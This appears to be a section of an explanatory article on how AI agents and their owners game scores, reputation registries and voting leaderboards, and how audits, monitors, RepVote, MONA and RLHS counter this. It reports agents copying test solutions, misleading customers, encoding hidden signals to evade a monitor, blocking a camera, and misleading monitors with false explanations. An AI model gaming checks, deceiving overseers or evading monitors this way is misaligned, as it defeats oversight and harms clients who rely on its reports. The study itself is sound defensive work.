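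SWE-bench Pro therefore had both faulty tests and models that cheated, and the two problems needed separate fixes. Correcting the tests would have let correct programs pass, but models could still have copied the solutions unless access to them was blocked. The two problems can also reinforce each other. ImpossibleBench, which makes tests faulty on purpose, shows that many agents will look for another way to pass when correct work fails.

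### Sales and votes are human reactions too

A company might score a sales agent on its sales instead of on ratings. The agent can still raise its score by misleading customers, because a sale is a measured result that depends on a customer's decision.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small language models, Qwen and Llama. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each audience member saw two messages, chose one, and gave reasons.

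In the version of the training reported below, the model learned to write the messages that most of the audience preferred and to predict why the audience preferred them. El and Zou then compared its messages with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked both models' messages equally. El and Zou also used another language model to look for false or misleading claims.

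| Task and model | Win rate against the original | Messages with false or misleading claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In the best-known result, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% of posts to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. The other increases were small, but they occurred even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful and the training did not directly reward false claims.

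The false claims were often minor details that made a message more vivid or specific. One sales pitch said that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing said that 80 people had died, when the article said at least 78.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one from the trained Llama model and one from the original. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience made the pitches more appealing to real people, but not that the false claims were the reason, since most pitches contained none.

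A designer can check whether a score leaves out human feedback by asking whether an agent could raise it just by changing what somebody believes. Sales fail this check because a false claim about silicone can increase them, whereas such a claim can't make a program pass an automatic test. Votes also fail, including those behind some public rankings of chatbots. Excluding star ratings from a sales agent's score therefore removes only some of its reasons to mislead customers.

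### Can an operator tell gaming from honest failure?

An agent's score can be too high because the agent gamed the test or because the scorer missed its mistakes. These two cases can look similar, as Kezendirane's order-matching task shows. In each row of the table, an agent has six orders to process, gets three right and scores 100%.

| What the agent did | Score | Correct orders | Score after undoing the manipulation |
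|---|---|---|---|
| Tried all six, made mistakes on three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Did three and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Did three and removed the others from its report | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows the score after replaying the agent's actions in a fresh copy of the simulator and undoing any manipulation of the final record, by putting missing orders back or removing unsupported "complete" marks. If the score falls, the manipulation had inflated it. In the first row there is nothing to undo, so the score stays at 100% even though half of the work is wrong.

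Operators can't always replay a job this way, so Kezendirane tested whether language models could spot the manipulation from a record of the agent's actions. In 60 runs, a small Llama agent tried to game the score 14 times and failed honestly 35 times. The score was too high in 29 of the honest failures. The models tested as monitors were another copy of the same Llama model and Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For comparison, a simple program checked for the two known tricks.

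The last column of the next table gives the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen gaming attempt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score. Random guessing would give 0.5.

| Monitor | Gaming attempts caught | Honest failures flagged | Honest successes flagged | Probability of ranking correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, told to judge by effect on the score | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 8 | 0.64 |
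| Llama, told to look for the two tricks | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 | 4 of 9 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, told to judge by effect on the score | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.80 |
| Program that checks for the two tricks | 14 of 14 | 1 of 35 | 0 of 9 | 0.98 |

False alarms matter a lot if they lower an agent's standing, because honest work is usually much more common than gaming. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs, of which it games 20, fails 200 honestly and completes 780 properly. At the rates in the table, the more suspicious Llama monitor would catch about 19 of the gamed jobs but raise about 460 false alarms. Gemini would catch 13 and raise about 6. These rates are very uncertain because the experiment included only 14 gaming attempts. The 95% interval for Gemini's 0.80 runs from 0.66 to 0.93.

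Gemini was much worse at detecting a trick it had not been told about. In 25 further runs, a scripted agent added extra orders to its report to raise its completion rate. Gemini usually described this correctly but never flagged it as manipulation, even when its instructions defined manipulation as raising the score without real progress. The program also missed every case because it checked only for the original tricks.

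The Llama monitor flagged all 25 runs, and with the ordinary action record it flagged none of the 25 honest runs used for comparison. But its explanations were wrong each time, describing the agent as having removed orders when it had added them. When Kezendirane gave the monitor extra information about what each action had changed, it also flagged 15 of the honest runs.

The order-matching task is artificial and its agents were weak, but Zhong and colleagues found similar difficulties with stronger agents. Their language-model monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the simpler LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. One monitor accepted Claude Opus 4.1's explanation that it was preserving compatibility with older software. The agent had actually made the program prefer outdated settings that it had been instructed to replace.

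Even a correct label doesn't establish the agent's intent. Kezendirane's method can't distinguish a deliberate trick from confusion about which orders belong in the report. Intent doesn't affect the corrected score, since restoring the missing orders lowers it from 100% to 50% either way. It matters more if the operator wants to take away the agent's permissions, because a confused agent may only need clearer instructions.

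## How are the reputation scores of AI agents manipulated?

An agent's owner can inflate its score even if the agent hasn't learned to cheat. In a market where agents compete for work, a high score earns the owner money. The owner can post reviews under other names, or drop a name with a bad record and register a new one. Researchers have been able to measure some of this manipulation since early 2026, because one large register of agents and their reviews is public.

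### The ERC-8004 registries

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together, so no single company can alter or delete the entries. ERC-8004 is a standard for keeping records about AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains. It defines three registries:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. The number is a token, which the owner can sell or give away.
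- The reputation registry holds feedback about agents.
- The validation registry is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by somebody who runs the same job again.

The identity and reputation registries opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and, a few days later, on BNB Smart Chain and Base, two blockchains with lower fees. By mid-May, the three blockchains had more than 170,000 registered agents. The June 2026 study *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* found no validation registry in service on any of them.

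A feedback record contains the reviewer's account, the agent's ID number, a numerical value and up to two labels, such as "uptime" or "quality". The reviewer can optionally link to a file with evidence, such as proof of payment, but the registry doesn't check it. Reviewers can withdraw their feedback, which marks the record without deleting it, and anybody can attach a reply. A record proves only that an account submitted a value, although Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a company's guide for developers, describes these records as a history of how an agent has actually performed.

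In the registry that opened in January, any account can leave feedback without the agent's permission, except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) originally proposed that the agent authorise each client to give feedback when it accepted the client's job. That would have kept out strangers, including competitors, but an agent could still have authorised its owner's other accounts. A later draft from Ethereum acknowledged that authorisation only partly prevents spam and that Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, could still inflate the reputation of fake agents.

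The standard has no official reputation score. A client can ask the registry for an average, but has to list the reviewers to include, so the client must already know which reviewers to trust. The designers expected other organisations to build services that rate the reviewers. According to the June study, no such services existed yet.

### The first months of feedback

The June study covers every registration and feedback record on the three blockchains up to 13 May. Only 3% of the agents registered on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

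Few agents on Ethereum had any feedback either. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, OB-David reports that 95% of the roughly 34,000 agents registered on Ethereum by 9 June had no client on record, and only 35 had more than four. Registered agents rarely reviewed one another. OB-David asked for corrections, and one reader pointed out that agents may do much of their work together without any record of it on the blockchain.

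Even honest feedback is hard to average because reviewers choose their own labels and scales. On Ethereum, some records labelled "review" seem to use a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100, so a customer who gives 4 out of 5 can lower an agent's average. On Base, 730 records contain the agent's revenue instead of a rating, with values up to about 5,000.

One comparison suggests that the scores are a poor measure of an agent's quality. The researchers found 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. On BNB Smart Chain, nearly all of their average scores were between 90 and 100, while on Base the averages ranged from 40 to 100. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

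### Tracing reviewers to a common source of money

Creating a blockchain account is free, but posting feedback costs a small fee, so somebody has to send each new account money first. The researchers looked up the account that first funded each reviewer, then the account that first funded that one, and so on. They grouped reviewers whose money came from the same original account, linked the groups across the three blockchains, and flagged those reviewers as Sybils.

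| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Agents with feedback | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Of these, agents with no feedback left after removing flagged reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

On BNB Smart Chain, then, about 45 accounts wrote almost all the feedback.

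Some of the groups' behavior is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through the same program. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts never did anything again. On Ethereum, nine accounts with a common funder left 90 records about just three agents, and 89% of them were scores of 100.

The effect of flagged reviews on scores varied by blockchain. For agents with both flagged and unflagged feedback, the researchers recalculated the average score without the flagged reviews. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's average by 11 points. The increase was larger, at 15.9 points, for agents that offered a service, which are the ones a client might hire. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews had lowered the median agent's average by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference.

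The 20 accounts in the largest group on BNB Smart Chain wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, including 6,295 in a single day, or one every 14 seconds. Almost three quarters of the scores were exactly 70. The activity is clearly automated, but an owner trying to promote an agent would surely give it more than 70. The records might come from a test, an attempt to make the market look busy, or an automatic rating service that splits its work among several accounts.

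### How far to trust the Sybil counts

Two accounts with the same funder may belong to different people. Many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and an exchange may pay thousands of customers from one account. The researchers excluded funders that were programs, but exchanges usually pay out from ordinary accounts. Unless the researchers also removed known exchange accounts, their method will have flagged some strangers as members of a group. Tracing funding back several steps makes such accidental links more likely.

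The payment data give another reason for caution. On Base, 770 feedback records came with a claimed proof of payment, and the method flagged 713 of them (92.6%), the same share as for records with no evidence. The researchers conclude that the claims are worthless because nobody verifies them. But 669 of the 770 records contain a code that matches a real payment, so at least 612 of the flagged records must contain one.

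A cheat could have copied those codes from the public ledger or paid a second account of its own. However, all but one of the 669 payments went through a single marketplace's holding account. If that marketplace also put the first money into its users' accounts, the method would flag genuine customers because they all share a funder. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

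The method can also miss Sybils if their owner funds each account from a different source. It ignores programs as funders too, so the main count may have left out the 80 accounts on Base, which the researchers found through a separate analysis.

Even so, the main conclusion about BNB Smart Chain would hold if every other flag were wrong, because a group of 20 accounts with a single funder wrote about 74% of the feedback there. The exact share on Base is less certain, but a separate check points in the same direction. Only 6.2% of reviewers there had ever made the kind of payment that clients commonly use to pay agents, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid in another way, so this check doesn't prove that 90.6% of reviewers were fake, but it does show that most of the feedback didn't come from reviewers known to be customers.

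### How little it costs to move a score

Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and the highest possible rating is 100. The number of top ratings needed to lift the average to a target t is

n × (t − m) / (100 − t), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs 4 × (90 − 85) / (100 − 90) = 2 more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. The researchers applied this formula to feedback that seemed to use a scale of 0 to 100. On each of the three blockchains, the median agent needed a single top rating to reach 90, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The median fee for posting a rating was $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base.

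The real registry is easier to abuse than this because it doesn't restrict ratings to a 100-point scale. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero. A competitor could post that rating for the same fee as an honest review.

Agents have had little to gain from manipulating their scores so far. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could attribute, the median agent had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. The median is about 259 times the cost of a rating, but few people would go to much trouble for that amount. The researchers didn't investigate whether anyone lost money by relying on a manipulated score, and a client who counts only known reviewers would never see the manipulated average. The main danger is that people will give agents more valuable work because of scores like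 these.

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) cites a 2005 proof by Cheng and Friedman that no useful scoring rule can resist Sybil attacks if it treats all accounts alike and depends only on who rated whom. An attacker can create a fake copy of every account in the market and have the copies rate one another exactly as the real accounts did. The copy of the best-rated agent must get the same score as the original. To tell them apart, a client needs information from outside the ratings, such as where the accounts' money came from.

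### When does it pay to abandon a bad name?

Owners can also escape genuine bad reviews by starting again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick analysed this problem in 2001, when internet traders could already change their names easily. If a new name is free, nobody has to keep a record that is worse than a blank one. Clients therefore have reason to suspect that any newcomer may be a cheat who has changed names. According to Hu and colleagues' summary of the result, no stable arrangement does better than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse terms until they have proved themselves.

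In the earlier example of a seller with a good record, skimping on a job saved 20, and the record added 8 to the price of every job. A seller who was caught lost the 8 permanently. Now suppose the seller can start again under a new name that costs c, and gets the extra 8 back after N good jobs. Abandoning the old name pays if

20 > 8N + c.

If a new name is free and N = 2, the seller gains 20 by skimping and loses 16, so it ends up 4 ahead and can profit by skimping again each time it has rebuilt its record. With N = 3, it loses 24 and does better by staying honest. Clients can therefore discourage this kind of cheating by making newcomers do at least three jobs at the lower price. But an honest newcomer also loses 24 and may decide not to enter the market.

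Fake reviews undermine even this protection. If clients judge experience by the number of ratings, an owner on Base can post three fake ratings for less than one cent, and the new agent can charge the higher price from its first job. An owner might also buy an established agent's token, which comes with all of that agent's feedback.

### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

An agent with a better reputation may have more to steal, because clients trust it with larger sums, though people usually assume it also has more to lose by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either handle its clients' money honestly for a fee or take some of it and start again with a poor reputation. Clients decide how much money to entrust to the agent based on its average rating and the length of its record.

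A simplified version of the model shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose the agent handles an amount v in each period, earns a fee of f per unit, and could steal a share s of the amount. As before, γ sets how much later income counts. If business stays constant and we ignore the cost of doing good work,

staying honest is worth f × v / (1 − γ)

and cheating is worth s × v − (cost of starting again) + γ × (value of the new name).

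An agent that handles 1,000 per period and charges 5% earns 50 in fees, but it could steal half of what it handles, or 500. If the discount factor γ is 0.95, its future fees are worth 50 / 0.05 = 1,000, twice what it could steal. If starting again under a new name is free, honesty is still better unless the new name is worth more than about 526. If γ is 0.8, the fees are worth only 50 / 0.2 = 250, so the agent gains by stealing even if it never works again.

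If a better reputation increases the agent's business tenfold, the fees in the first case exceed the stolen money by 5,000 instead of 500, so the agent has a stronger reason to stay honest. In the second case, the stolen money exceeds the fees by 2,500 instead of 250, so the agent has a stronger reason to cheat. Reputation therefore encourages honesty among owners who expect plenty of future business, but may encourage cheating among owners who expect the agent or the market to be short-lived.

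Gatta and colleagues also compare two outcomes of a theft. The agent may keep its old name, with a lower rating but a long record, or it may have to start again without a record. If the future is otherwise the same, cheating is more tempting when part of the old reputation survives. New names that are easy to get are therefore less of a problem if clients really do ignore agents without a history.

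These results come from a model, not from observed thefts. They also assume that whoever controls the agent calculates its future income and acts on that calculation. This is a reasonable assumption about a dishonest owner, but less obviously true of the agent itself.

### What if somebody changes the agent behind the name?

A human seller's record describes the same person over time, but an AI agent's owner can replace its language model, instructions, tools or memory without changing its name. Hu and colleagues argue that this breaks the link between an agent's past and future behavior. An ERC-8004 identity, for example, belongs to an account and doesn't require the agent to keep using the same model.

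An owner can launder a reputation by keeping a respected name and changing the agent behind it, by dropping a bad name and starting a fresh copy of the same agent, or by copying somebody else's trusted agent, modifying it and benefiting from its resemblance to the original.

Clients find it particularly hard to notice when an agent's model is replaced with a worse one. Suppose an agent has succeeded in 380 of 400 jobs, or 95%. Its owner then switches to a cheaper model that succeeds only 70% of the time. After another 50 jobs, the record shows 415 successes out of 450, or 92%, which still looks excellent. The owner may not intend to deceive anyone, since companies often update the models that other companies' agents run on.

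An owner can also build up an agent's reputation in order to exploit it. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that completes many small jobs within hours, then uses the resulting reputation to cheat on one valuable job. A person would need months to build the same reputation.

Hu and colleagues also argue that a bad rating doesn't punish an agent the way it punishes a person, who is hurt by it, remembers it and tries to avoid another. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while it is in use, so a bad rating changes nothing in the model unless somebody retrains it. The agent's memory may contain a note about the rating, but the owner can delete the note. They conclude that reputation is the wrong kind of tool for governing agents.

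Reputation can influence most of today's agents through their owners, who care about income, even if the agents don't care about their records. An owner who sees the ratings fall can rewrite the agent's instructions or buy a better model, and the agent may improve faster than a human seller would. Because an agent's parts are easy to replace, its record is a poor guide to its future work, but its owner can also respond to complaints more easily.

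Hu and colleagues accept that people can hold a known operator responsible. They expect this to become harder as agents hire other agents, since the person at the end of the chain may have little understanding of what went wrong and little power to prevent it. They also point to agents that have no owner and control their own money. But the problem also arises when an agent has an owner. The owner of an ERC-8004 identity may be an anonymous account, and an anonymous owner who can start again for almost nothing has little reason to care about a bad rating. For a bad rating to be an effective deterrent, the loss has to fall on somebody who can change the agent and can't easily abandon its identity.

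### Rankings built on votes

Companies also compete for high ranks in public rankings of language models. Some of these rankings are based entirely on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, users compare pairs of answers without seeing the models' names, and the website calculates each model's score from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

A developer can raise its ranking by entering many versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues report that Chatbot Arena let some companies test versions privately in this way, and that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average.

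In the same release, Meta used the name Llama 4 Maverick for two different models. The version it first entered in the ranking was tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public.

Singh and colleagues also found that large companies received much more of Arena's data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with freely available parameters shared about 30%. A company can use that data to train its models for the kinds of questions Arena's users ask.

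The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed the analysis, saying that any developer could submit models for testing and that it wasn't unfair to one company if another chose to submit more. This response addresses the complaint about access better than the one about accuracy. Even if every developer had the same right to 27 attempts, those who used it would get higher scores than those who didn't. New votes after a model's release would gradually remove the part of the score that was due to luck, but not the advantage of having picked the version that voters found most flattering.

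Others could manipulate the votes directly. Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent this, but in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Huang, Nasr and colleagues correctly identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. This would let an attacker vote for a chosen model whenever it appears. In a simulation, about a thousand votes were enough to change the ranking.

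An attacker can also help a model by voting in matchups where it doesn't appear. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), Min, Pang and colleagues point out that a vote against a close rival helps because the scores depend on one another. Using about 1.7 million past votes, they estimated that a few hundred rigged votes of this kind could move a model up the ranking. Both teams tested their attacks on simulated or past votes, so their results show that the ranking was vulnerable, not that any company had rigged it.

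## How can human feedback be used without making it a target?

Counting ratings and overrides directly towards an agent's score gives the agent a reason to manipulate people, but ignoring them leaves out whatever people notice. Between these extremes, a company can investigate what people report and score only the findings, ask people to judge the work at a different time, or limit what a good score allows an agent to do.

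### Counting what a check finds

A reviewer's override can trigger a check, and only the check's finding then affects the agent's score. Suppose a reviewer stops a payment. The agent loses points only if the payment was wrong and the agent had presented it as routine. It loses nothing if the payment was correct and the reviewer stopped it because the supplier's name looked unfamiliar, or if the agent had flagged the payment as doubtful, which is what the company wants it to do.

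Besides checking overridden payments, the company needs random audits, because nobody overrode the concealing agent's six most harmful errors. Suppose the agent earns 1 point per payment, an auditor examines a random 20% of the payments that go out, and the agent loses 25 points for each wrong payment the auditor finds. The concealing agent makes 100 payments, 6 of them wrong. The auditor finds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 of these on average, which lowers the agent's expected score by 1.2 × 25 = 30 points, from 100 to 70. The open agent makes 95 payments, all correct, and scores 95.

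A one-in-five chance of losing 25 points is an average loss of 5, which is what a wrong payment costs the company. The audit therefore has the same average effect as deducting 5 points for every wrong payment, which the company could do only if it could detect them all.

The penalty for an error revealed by an override should be 5 points, not 25. An error the reviewer misses carries an average penalty of only 5, so a 25-point penalty for overridden errors would give an agent that conceals its doubts a reason to mislead the reviewer more thoroughly. If the average penalty is 5 for both kinds of error, the agent's eight concealed errors lower its expected score by 40 points, to 60, however many the reviewer catches. The agent then gains nothing by making the reviewer less likely to notice them.

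These figures assume that the auditor recognises every wrong payment. If the auditor recognises only a share d of the wrong payments examined, then under random audits alone the concealing agent's expected score is 100 − 30d, which beats the open agent's 95 if d is below one sixth. An auditor who, like the reviewer, catches two errors in eight would still leave openness slightly ahead, 95 to 92.5. The auditor must also avoid marking correct payments as wrong, because doing so 1% of the time would take almost 5 points a day from the open agent.

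The agent also mustn't be able to predict or influence the audit. If it knows that auditors look only at payments above a certain size, it can be open about those and conceal its doubts about the rest.

Auditing a fifth of the open agent's payments means 19 audits a day. Openness gains the company the value of 31 correct payments a day, so if the agent is open because of the audits, they are worthwhile as long as each costs less than about 1.6 times the value of a correct payment. The company could instead audit 2% of payments and deduct 250 points per error, which has the same average effect for a tenth of the work. But the auditor would then find no errors by the concealing agent on 89% of days, so training would need far more data to detect the difference. One mistaken finding would also take 250 points from an honest agent, and an anonymous owner might abandon the agent's name to escape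 such a large loss.

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested a related design in which agents report one another. In their simulations, agents advertise products on social media, compete as chatbots or share a fishery. Half of the agents are bad actors. Some are language models that the researchers trained on bad advice or insecure code, and others are told to win at all costs, in some versions by abusing the reporting system.

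At first, any report removed the reported agent. Bad agents filed false reports to remove competitors, even though the models trained on bad advice and insecure code had learned nothing about reporting. In the social media and chatbot simulations, those models got good agents removed nearly as fast as bad ones.

Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model examine each reported agent's recent actions, and removed the agent only if the model found a clear violation. Across 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, the check separated good agents from bad ones better in 11 and equally well in the other. This is fairly good evidence for acting on findings instead of reports, although the reports came from agents, not people.

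The check doesn't penalize false reports, so a bad agent can file another one in the next round, and that report has to be checked too. Ye and Steinhardt tried removing agents whose reports turned out to be false. This worked very well against agents instructed to abuse the system, but in one combination it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because it also punished good agents for honest mistakes. A company that punished its reviewers for mistaken overrides would probably get fewer overrides, including fewer of the ones it needs.

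### Giving more weight to accurate reporters

A milder response to false reports is to give them less influence. In Ye and Steinhardt's *RepVote*, each reporter has a reputation,

(2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports),

so a new reporter starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the agent it accuses, and the system checks that agent once its suspicion score reaches 2/3. A new reporter can therefore trigger a check alone. After one false report its reputation falls to 1/2, and it needs support from another report. Each check updates the reputation of everyone who contributed to it and resets the suspicion score.

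A reporter can defeat RepVote by mixing true and false reports. If it files one true report for every two false ones, its reputation after n such sets is (2 + n) / (3 + 3n), which falls towards 1/3 but never reaches it. Two such reporters can therefore trigger a check of an innocent agent however many false reports they have already filed. Each check costs money and may wrongly condemn the agent.

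If every false report counted three times, reputations would settle lower, but a reporter that is right half the time would still keep a reputation of 1/4. *EscRepVote* makes each false report count for more than the one before. The first counts as k false reports, the second as 2k, the third as 3k and so on, so f false reports count as k × f(f + 1)/2. The table shows the resulting reputations for k = 3.

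| Reporter's record | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 true, 2 false | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 10 true, 20 false | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| 90 true, 10 false | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| 900 true, 100 false | 0.90 | 0.06 |

EscRepVote did better than RepVote in 10 of the 12 combinations, and better than checking every report in 10. It ranked first or second among the five designs in 11. In eight combinations, its checks also used less computing than checking every report. No design was best in every combination, but EscRepVote seems the safest choice for somebody who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

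The last two rows of the table show that a human reviewer who is right nine times out of ten loses most of their influence after a thousand reports, because the penalty keeps growing. The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too short for this to matter much. A company could let old mistakes expire, but then a dishonest reporter could also regain influence by waiting.

Weighting feedback by each reviewer's reputation also doesn't catch errors that nobody reports. A reviewer who misses six wrong payments because the agent misled them has filed no false reports, so their reputation stays high. Finding those payments would still require random audits.

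### Protecting people from retaliation

People with accurate complaints may keep quiet if complaining can hurt them. eBay had this problem when buyers and sellers rated each other and each rating was visible to everyone immediately. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012), in *Engineering Trust*, studied about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left problematic ratings (negative, neutral or later withdrawn), the seller had rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who left a negative rating did so a median of 0.77 days after a negative rating from the buyer, compared with 2.98 days after a positive one.

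The order and speed of the ratings suggest retaliation, although a bad trade can also leave both sides unhappy. Many buyers seem to have expected retaliation. In more than 70% of cases where the buyer left a problematic rating and the seller a positive one, the buyer had waited for the seller to rate first.

Bolton and colleagues compared two remedies. One is *blind feedback*, in which neither side sees the other's rating until it is too late to react. The other, which eBay adopted, lets buyers leave additional ratings that sellers can't reciprocate. The published version of *Engineering Trust* reports that, in laboratory experiments, changing how feedback reaches traders led to more accurate reputations, more trust and more efficient trade.

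Blind feedback risks losing useful ratings, because many traders leave a rating in return for one. Sellers left a rating 87% of the time if the buyer had already done so, and 51% of the time if not. Satisfied traders might stop rating if they don't expect a rating in return, and the record would then make the market look worse than it is. eBay's choice carried less of this risk because it kept the mutual ratings and added one-sided ones.

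An AI agent that remembers who overrode it could do something similar, such as sending its doubtful invoices to a more lenient reviewer. The company can't hide an override from the agent, since the payment stops. But it can hold back ratings and audit results until there are enough of them that neither the agent nor its owner can tell who gave which. This would also make it harder for an agent to learn particular people's weaknesses, as the therapy chatbot did. The delay wouldn't help if the agent had only one client. It also wouldn't have changed the behaviour of Starsky's safety driver, who had no retaliation to fear and let mistakes pass to protect the company's score.

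### Judging a step before its results are known

An agent can sometimes gain from an early step that makes a later judgment more favourable, such as scheduling doubtful payments for hours when no reviewer is on duty. In *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose removing this gain by changing how training assigns credit to each step.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards expected from all later steps. MONA replaces those later rewards, so the agent maximises

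reward for this step + approval of this step.

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. The overseer can think far ahead but must not look at what the step led to. An agent that delays a payment until an unsupervised hour therefore gets no credit for avoiding later overrides, and gets approval only if the overseer can see a good reason for the delay.

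Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program. It earned points for each valid and correct test, even if the tests didn't cover the whole problem. It then earned points if its program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that a poor program could pass. The model trained with MONA earned fewer points but wrote better programs, judged by a separate, thorough set of tests. The researchers had told the model to start out as a bad programmer so that training could improve it, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

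In the second experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while comparing the applicant's income with their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its decisions became much less accurate. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by the swap and was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality.

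The third experiment used a small simulated world in which an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the run when it sees a box go in. The agent can use one box to block the camera and then push both boxes into the hole. If that takes 20 extra steps, the agent gains 1 point and loses 0.2, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Blocking earns nothing immediately, and with MONA the agent didn't learn to do it. When the researchers included rewards from further ahead in training, the agent blocked the camera again.

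The approval has to stay independent of results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers calculated the approval by passing each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model and measuring how well the copy decided. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because the copy responded to that signal. A forecast can cause the same problem. If an overseer used a prediction market to forecast how well the loan decision would turn out, the traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward.

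MONA also doesn't help when a single step is enough to cheat. The programming agent could still write code that returned the expected answers to its tests, and a chatbot could still flatter a user in one reply. MONA also wouldn't stop the invoice agent from labeling a doubtful invoice as routine if the overseer couldn't tell the difference. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its steps. They suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

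MONA can also make an agent less capable, because it won't teach the agent a good strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later admired, and an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the time being, given this loss of ability and the limited harm that systems could do at that point.

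Approval from a person or a trained model will be less reliable than the approval in the camera experiment, which was calculated from how the task should go. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced that calculated approval with simple models that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the original team's data, a neural network version of the agent exploited the camera 91.5% of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA. With Heath's best learned approval, the agent also never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original MONA agent.

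This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. An agent that usually fails at the task has few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained his agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of his results come from a single run. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task, or to block the camera.

### Judging after the results are known

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets people rate advice only after they have seen its results. A user who rates a chatbot straight after the conversation is rating a prediction of how things will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction, but not a result that depends only on the facts.

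Waiting for real results is slow and could harm people, so RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) simulates the results. In the main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer on three products whose features only the chatbot can see. A larger language model plays the customer, chooses a product, learns whether it has the feature the customer needed, and then rates the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues also scored the customer's actual outcome. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the necessary feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 500 when the cheapest suitable one costs 400 scores 0.8.

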